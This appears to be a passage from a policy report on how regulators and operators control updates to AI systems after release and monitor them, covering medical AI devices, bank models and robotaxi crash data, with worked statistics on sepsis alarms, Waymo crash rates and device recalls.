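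Deciding whether an update needs approval is easy for a car's music player but harder for a retrained driving model. An engineer who edits a braking rule knows which behaviour will change, whereas retraining a model to merge better on motorways might also change how the car responds to cyclists. The manufacturer has to test far more than merging to find such side effects.

In the United States, NHTSA does not approve vehicle designs, so it does not approve updates either. A manufacturer may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires, and if an update fixes a safety defect, it counts as a recall. But no federal standard covers driving, so a company can generally send new driving software to its whole fleet based on its own tests. Waymo, for example, uses internal criteria to decide whether to release an update, a decision in which an authority would share in Europe.

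Permits and exemptions give regulators some control over changes after release. A company in California needs an amended permit to drive on roads or in weather that its current permit does not cover, but a new model can drive quite differently within the same limits. Zoox also depends on operational authorisations from NHTSA, but only because its vehicles need a federal exemption.

### Changes to banks' capital models

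An EU bank needs permission to use its own model to calculate capital for credit risk. A 2014 European Commission regulation determines which later changes to the model also need permission, based partly on how they affect the bank's risk-weighted assets. These are the total of the bank's loans, each adjusted for its risk, and the bank's minimum capital is a percentage of that total.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
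|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets fall by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the bank's credit risk as a whole | Obtain approval first |
| They fall by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months before |
| Smaller effect | Usually report it afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a bank has €200 billion in risk-weighted assets for credit risk, including €20 billion for mortgages. A new mortgage model that cuts the mortgage figure by 13% reduces the bank's total by 1.3%. Both percentages are just below the approval thresholds, so the bank only has to give notice. A 16% cut to the mortgage figure would need approval. Some changes in method need approval whatever their effect on capital, and banks may not split a large change into several small ones to avoid the thresholds.

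These thresholds leave less room for argument than the FDA's test of whether a change "could significantly affect" safety. They count only falls in risk-weighted assets, which makes sense because banks gain from underestimating risk. But a change can make a model less accurate without lowering these assets. If a new mortgage model overestimates the risk of safe borrowers and underestimates that of risky ones, the errors may cancel out, leaving the bank's capital unchanged while it misprices its loans. Supervisors therefore also need the rules on methods, which depend more on judgement.

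### When another company changes the model

Change control rules generally assume that the maker decides when its product changes, but the maker may not control this if the product is built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies use as a component. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can update it for everyone at once. A symptom-checking app could give different advice from one day to the next even though its maker had changed nothing. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA raises this problem in its August discussion paper.

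A change control plan alone cannot solve the problem of updates made by an outside model developer, because the plan requires testing before release and a device maker cannot hold back an update that it does not control. Covington notes that FDA therefore asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that would help makers detect such updates and respond to them. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate with the developer for the right to stay on a fixed version and for advance notice of changes. A company could also run its own copy of a downloadable model, which would give it full control over updates but make it responsible for running and securing the model.

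Staying on a fixed version only postpones the problem if the developer eventually retires it, because the device maker must then move to a model that may answer every question differently. FDA is considering whether makers could repeat the original benchmarks after such a change, and a change control plan is one option for authorising it. It is unclear whether "replace the underlying model" would be specific enough for the plan's list of changes, because even with precise acceptance criteria, the change is about as broad as a software change can be.

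In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether makers could detect unannounced changes by rerunning a performance test every night. Suppose an app answers 500 test questions and normally gets 475 (95%) right. Assuming the answers are independent, an alarm set at 460 or fewer correct answers would go off falsely about once a year. If an update reduces accuracy to 90%, the alarm has about a 94% chance of going off on the first night. If accuracy falls only to 93%, the chance is about 20%, so patients might use the worse version for several days. The test would also miss any change that affects only questions outside the test set.

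FDA's proposed master file, which a foundation model's developer could choose to submit in confidence, might also help. According to Innolitics, it could include the model's architecture, details of its training data and known failures, results for different groups of people, and commitments to give notice of updates. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a developer stand out from its competitors, but this would work only if medical customers were worth competing for. Most of the file would describe the model as submitted, so an update could make it outdated. The commitment to give notice of changes may therefore be the most useful part for device makers. With 60 days' warning, for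 example, a maker could test the new model and, if it failed, switch to another or withdraw the affected feature before the new model's answers reached patients.

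## Monitoring medical AI in use

Even a locked model can lose accuracy as patients and scanners change. Changes in clinical operations and computer systems can also reduce accuracy, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*. Post-market monitoring is supposed to catch the decline, but the main official channels depend on someone noticing an error and reporting it.

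### Faults that nobody reports

Suppose a clinic uses retinal software that performs as well as IDx-DR did in its trial, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. About 24% of the people in that trial had the disease, and at that rate about three quarters of positive results are correct. If only 8% of the clinic's patients have the disease, only 45% of the software's positive results are correct. The clinic sends many healthy people to specialists, but it has no malfunction to report, because the software makes false alarms at the rate the maker disclosed.

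If a new camera or scanner produces images that differ in contrast from those the developers used, the software may miss more disease even though its output looks the same as usual.

Changes in workflow can also make a tool less effective. One widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. If the laboratory takes longer to return blood counts, more patients fall ill before the alarm can help them, even though the software works as designed.

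Human review can hide errors as well as catch them. If a doctor glances at an X-ray and accepts the software's mistaken reading, the mistake enters the record as the doctor's diagnosis and isn't reported as a software error. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which doctors ignore a tool they find useless and nobody would normally think to report it.

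### Reports, study orders and surveillance plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the FDA when the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must tell the maker about serious injuries, and both the maker and the FDA about deaths. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

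These duties cover only medical devices. Software that only transcribes clinical notes probably falls outside FDA oversight, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The FDA may therefore never learn of an error such as a wrong dose in a transcribed note.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order the maker of a Class II or III device to run a surveillance study after release. The FDA can do this if, for example, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and must start the study within 15 months, and the FDA can generally require up to three years of surveillance. An order could require the maker of an AI stroke detector to compare the detector's results with final diagnoses at 20 hospitals, which would reveal errors that no individual doctor had noticed.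 But the FDA has to suspect a problem, or at least have a question, before it issues an order, and the study may take years to provide an answer.

EU law requires a surveillance plan for every device from the start. The plan must explain how the maker will actively collect data on the device in use and include indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Makers of Class IIb and III devices update their safety reports every year, and makers of Class IIa devices at least every two years. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Reporting trends suits AI better than a duty triggered by single injuries, because a gradual decline in performance appears first as a trend. However, each maker proposes its own thresholds, and outsiders can rarely read the plans.

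### What the FDA's database shows about AI

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues searched it for 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device.

A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure, since the four product types with the most reports add up to only 82%. Either way, most AI devices had no reports.

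The number of reports about a device doesn't show how safe it is. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The two leading makers may simply report more diligently than others, and some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the data involved that monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device.

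Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters particularly for AI, because software that works well in one hospital may fail in another.

The main problem is that each form describes one event affecting one patient, and more complete forms would not solve this. If software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single patient's report would reveal this. Nor would a single report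 reveal that software misses more disease in women than in men. The form also offers only three types of event (malfunction, injury and death), and none fits a gradual loss of accuracy.

Other regulators' databases have similar gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search across several countries. Researchers had to screen many entries by hand because the device naming system has no AI-specific codes.

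### How many hospitals test their own tools

Hospitals can see what makers and regulators often cannot, namely what later happened to the patient. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024. It asked those hospitals how they check it:

| Check | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models | Did not know |
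|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A widely quoted study of the previous year's survey reported much lower figures. According to the University of Minnesota, it found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models checked their accuracy and 44% checked for bias. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. ONC's own figures for 2023 are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias when counting hospitals that checked any of their models, but 63% and 44% when counting only those that checked all or most. Hospitals did improve between the two years, mainly by testing more of the models they already had.

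Hospitals reported on their own practice in this survey, and only about half of those invited replied. A hospital could answer "yes" whether it studied patient outcomes every year or only read the supplier's marketing material. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins or built their own tools. Hospitals that buy a tool because they lack technical staff are therefore less likely to find out whether it works.

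### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a leading American supplier of patient record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and alerted staff when the score was high. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its scores with patient outcomes at their own hospital. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute.

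The results, published in 2021, were poor. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, partly over the reference standard. The Michigan researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, while Epic had used billing codes. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes show what a hospital charged for but not when the patient fell ill. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level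 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the model's AUC, its ability to rank patients by risk, ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different machine-learning method, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. To compare them fairly, they set each alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

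| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients without any sign that something was wrong.

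The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have given a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported poor results for version 1, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it. Version 2 was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals.

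### ECRI's survey and its contract with the FDA

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to estimate how often AI harms patients. The share who were unsure may be more useful, because most respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

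The AI tools that respondents encountered most often were "ambient scribes", which listen to consultations and draft notes. These tools probably fall outside FDA oversight, a gap that ECRI's own reporting network could fill. The network has collected reports of device problems since 1972, and ECRI expanded it in August 2026 to cover AI errors, including those that staff catch in time. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. But the network relies on voluntary reports, so it too will miss errors that nobody notices.

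ECRI is also starting work that does not depend on individual reports. On December 3, 2026, it announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, calls this a nationwide surveillance system, with public dashboards and 12 months of data from participating hospitals, and reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had been more cautious in November. He described a framework that ECRI still had to develop with hospitals, and gave no timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

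### Are existing quality systems enough?

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices after release. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA's questions covered performance measures, the events that should trigger a closer look, and how to respond.

Device makers mostly argued against new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes AdvaMed as saying the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said every maker must already run a quality system that gathers feedback, handles complaints and corrects faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that makers already study device logs. A second set of rules could duplicate this work and take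 engineers away from fixing problems.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks for standards that would set performance measures and thresholds for further evaluation, and require vendors to keep users informed. It also asks the FDA to expand its reporting form to cover AI-specific problems, such as a mismatch between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. The association's members would benefit if this work fell to vendors. The association also asked the FDA to exempt decision-support tools that are not legally devices, although those tools can lose accuracy in the same way.

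Not all patients' representatives agree with the hospitals. ECRI, which campaigns for patient safety, says the industry cannot improve AI tools enough without better data on their errors. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates, urged the FDA to rely on its existing regulatory tools, though it says these include mandatory studies of high-risk devices.

The makers are right that a quality system can include good monitoring of AI, and a maker could track every hospital's results under the current rules. But the parts of the rules they cite do not set a minimum accuracy in use, and a complaints procedure works only if someone complains. Device logs record the software's output but not whether the patient had the disease. Makers need outcome data from hospitals to calculate sensitivity, so a new duty on makers alone would not be enough.

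The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a cheaper system for riskier devices that combines regular retests on stored data with registries of results from many hospitals. A locked program will normally give the same answers to the same stored images every year, so the retests can detect changes in the software, but only the registries could detect changes in the patients or scanners.

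### A workable monitoring plan

A useful plan states what the hospital will measure, what result will trigger action, and who must act. Consider a hypothetical hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month, whose alarm caught 60% of them before treatment began when the hospital first tested it. Its plan might look like this:

| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged before treatment | 50 or fewer of 100 in a month | Chief medical information officer | Review the missed cases within a week; suspend the alarm if it is at fault |
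| Share of alerts that are correct | Below 15% for two months | Head of the sepsis team | Adjust the alarm level and retest |
| Emergency patients with no blood count after an hour | Above 20% in a week | Head of the emergency department | Find the cause of the delay |
| Change of software, laboratory equipment or record system | Any change | Head of clinical IT | Retest on recent patients |

The first trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the model still catches 60% of cases and the cases are independent, it will catch 50 or fewer by chance in about 3% of months, causing a false alarm roughly once every three years. If its sensitivity falls to 45%, the trigger has an 87% chance of going off in the first month. If sensitivity falls only to 55%, the chance is 18% each month, so the hospital should also look at results over a longer period.

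The hospital needs a way to identify sepsis independently of the alarm. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts can prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers then use to define a case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Two clinicians could review a random sample of records each month without seeing the alerts. The sample should include patients whom nobody treated for sepsis, since both the doctors and the software may have missed cases among them.

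The plan should give each role to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which makes it easy for each to assume another will act. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. Any nurse or doctor should be able to override it for a patient, but suspending it or bringing it back needs someone with authority over the whole unit. Staff also need a fallback, such as regular bedside checks, while the tool is off. The hospital should also tell the maker, which may be able to see whether other customers have the same problem.

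A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need ten months to collect the 100 cases in this example. Ten such hospitals could pool their results and run the test every month, but good results at nine might hide a failure at the tenth.

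## Learning from the crash record of automated vehicles

A robotaxi company nearly always knows when one of its cars has crashed, whereas a hospital may never learn that its software missed a case. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes, and researchers have used the reports to compare Waymo's fleet with human drivers.

### What companies must report

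The rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order applies only to companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, and covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash had one of these results:

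| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Yes | Yes | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Yes | No | Five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |

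The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified the facts, so first reports can be incomplete. Companies can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

This version took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA relaxed the order, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal it. Companies previously had to report any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, however slight. They no longer have to report a minor bump in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi, unless it meets one of the five-day criteria. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. The number of reports could fall, and the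 share in which the robotaxi hit something could rise, without any change in how the cars drive.

In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) left the order unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

### Why raw counts mislead

The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes than another may simply have more vehicles covering many more miles. Some commenters wanted mileage added in 2026, but NHTSA declined. It said the order was an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It added that it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

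Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the narrative of what happened. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

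The analysis started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and about a quarter of those were excluded because they were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving. Many of the remaining 736 crashes were trivial. Human drivers, by contrast, failed to report more than half of their crashes to the police in 2019, including about a third of the crashes that caused injuries.

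To put the two on the same footing, the researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes, maybe or no. The choice of which answers to count changes the result completely, as their figures for Waymo's cars with no human driver show:

| Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
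|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it compares crashes as minor as a scraped bumper with crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, the more conservative of the other two.

Even an objective criterion, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can be a poor measure of crash severity. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage, so a tow is weaker evidence of severity for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car.

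### From crash counts to a rate ratio

The 68% figure comes from comparing crashes per mile. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million driverless miles, while human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 in 221,992 million miles. Both rates exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

- Waymo: 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 crashes per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 crashes per million miles
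- Ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's small count. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125, so the 95% confidence interval is:

0.32 × e<sup>±1.96 × 0.125</sup> = 0.25 to 0.40

If the researchers classified the crashes correctly, Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 75% lower than the human rate.

Results for single cities are less certain. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

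The record also shows how the cars crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, although the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference. The second figure matters because a robotaxi that brakes abruptly could avoid hitting anything but cause other drivers to hit it.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers published the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reported reduction was 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

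On its safety website, Waymo has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published totals. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
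| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |

The count of three could rise, because Waymo includes a crash in that row only after a police report confirms its severity, and it cannot always get the report before publishing.

The human benchmark is the most debatable part of the comparison. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury crash rate by almost half. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers a much wider area, including Oakland, and has no correction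 for unreported crashes.

Waymo's approach is reasonable if its cars spend most of their time on busy streets where people crash more, but it requires more assumptions. The direction of the result doesn't depend on these assumptions, since Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76% below even the lower benchmark. However, that figure is based on only five crashes.

Injury figures also overstate how well robotaxis drive, because many travel empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study. Jang looked at all operators and found that 28% of fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and empty cars add to traffic.

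### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

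Liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they show more directly than crash counts how often Waymo's cars cause harm. But the study is not independent of Waymo, which published it, and Quartz (2026) describes the reinsurer Swiss Re as a collaborator in the company's research. The IIHS study's authors and judgements are independent, although it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

The methods all have weaknesses, but they would all have to be wrong by a lot in the same direction for Waymo's cars to crash as often as human drivers on these streets. Crashing less often than the average human driver doesn't show that the cars meet the higher standard of a competent and careful driver.

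### Why Tesla's robotaxis cannot be compared yet

Tesla's public record is much smaller. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item based on an Electrek report, puts Tesla's driverless mileage at 380,000 in July 2026, less than 1% of the distance in the IIHS study. Over 380,000 miles, human drivers would have on average about 1.5 police-reported crashes and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 0.5, so a single crash would be unsurprising in either case.

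It is also unclear who was driving in some crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more crash reports from Tesla, one of them classified as a remote operator collision. If a person was steering the car remotely, the crash reveals little about the software. The federal data do not distinguish remote steering from remote advice, so the classification alone does not show whether a person was steering.

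When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to supervise. Crashes from these supervised trips should not be compared with crashes from Waymo's driverless trips, because the employee may have prevented some crashes. A fair comparison would need Tesla's mileage for each city and month, with supervised and driverless trips listed separately. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report these figures.

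### California's disengagement reports

Before driverless services were common, the best-known public measure was the disengagement. California required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year how far they had driven and how often the system failed or the safety driver had to take over. Journalists used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Waymo and other developers rightly criticised the rankings. A company testing on quiet suburban roads could go 20,000 miles between disengagements while a better system went only 5,000 in a city centre. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to count. Worse, the measure rewarded safety drivers for waiting to see whether the car would get out of a dangerous situation by itself. And it applied only to testing, so it did not cover commercial driverless services.

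The rewritten rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles first proposed in April 2025 replace these reports with more specific ones on hard braking, stuck vehicles, mileage and system failures that affect driving. Hard braking and stuck vehicles are easier to define than a necessary takeover, and they can reveal problems before anyone is hurt. Companies could still reduce hard braking by making the car brake too late, so regulators need to read these figures alongside crash data.

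### Deaths, new cities and events without a crash

The record is not yet large enough to establish Waymo's death rate. On the streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo had been involved in only two, that would still be compatible with a rate no better than that of human drivers. Waymo's website combines deaths with serious injuries, which makes the numbers larger but doesn't establish the death rate.

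The totals also combine several years of software versions, and nearly 90% of the miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Quartz, analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A good record in Phoenix is some reason to expect safe driving in a similar city, but it is weak evidence of how the cars will handle snow or motorways.

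Some failures never enter the record because no collision occurs. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash under the order if the robotaxi doesn't contribute to a collision. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies.

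Researchers may not be able to keep up with the crashes that companies do report. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports on automated driving systems a year, while Teoh and colleagues call reading narratives by hand unsustainable after fewer than 1,000 incidents. Jang used a language model instead. It was accurate on simple facts such as airbag deployment, but it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the framing of the operators, who write the narratives. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

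### No crash rate triggers a decision

No regulator appears to have tied a decision to a threshold in these data. NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to look into, and its order sets no crash rate at which a company must stop or may expand. Even Zoox's 2025 exemption, which required the company to submit and discuss data before expanding its fleet, did not make expansion depend on the results.

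A simple threshold for injury crashes could work much like the count of exceptions for banks' trading models. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a quarter. At the rates in the IIHS study, it would have about three injury crashes if it were as safe as Waymo and about 15 if it were no safer than human drivers. A rule that required a review after eight injury crashes would falsely flag the safer fleet in fewer than one quarter in 100 and correctly flag the less safe fleet in 98% of quarters. NHTSA could apply such a rule today only to companies that volunteer their mileage.

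## Stopping, recalling and penalising

If no error rate or crash rate forces a decision, someone has to choose to stop a faulty system. In the United States the company usually makes that choice first, and a regulator can overrule it:

| System | Who can stop it | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The maker, by voluntary recall; FDA can order one | Judgement about the risk to health |
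| Robotaxi, federal rules | The company, by recall; NHTSA can order one | Judgement about safety, or a breach of a standard |
| Robotaxi, California | The DMV, by restricting or suspending a permit | Judgement about public safety |
| Trading algorithm | The broker's own software, by blocking orders | Limits that the broker set in advance |
| Credit model | The bank; supervisors can issue orders | Judgement about unsafe practice, or a breach of law |

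### Recalls of medical AI

The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but nearly all device recalls are voluntary. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to tell the agency.

Two studies counted recalls of AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed devices through August 2024.

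| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Adjusted link with missing evidence (95% interval) | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (1.6–4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high where study information was missing (0.84–3.52) |

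The 60 devices in the first study had 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. The share of recalls that came within the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Both studies link recalls to missing clinical evidence, but they used nearly the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The link also weakens after adjustment. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, a ratio of three to one. For a typical device with the same other characteristics, the estimated risk of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The interval around the 1.39 in the table includes 1, which would mean no link. The researchers still call the risk higher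 because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. However, their method is designed to pull uncertain estimates towards no effect, so the true link could be stronger.

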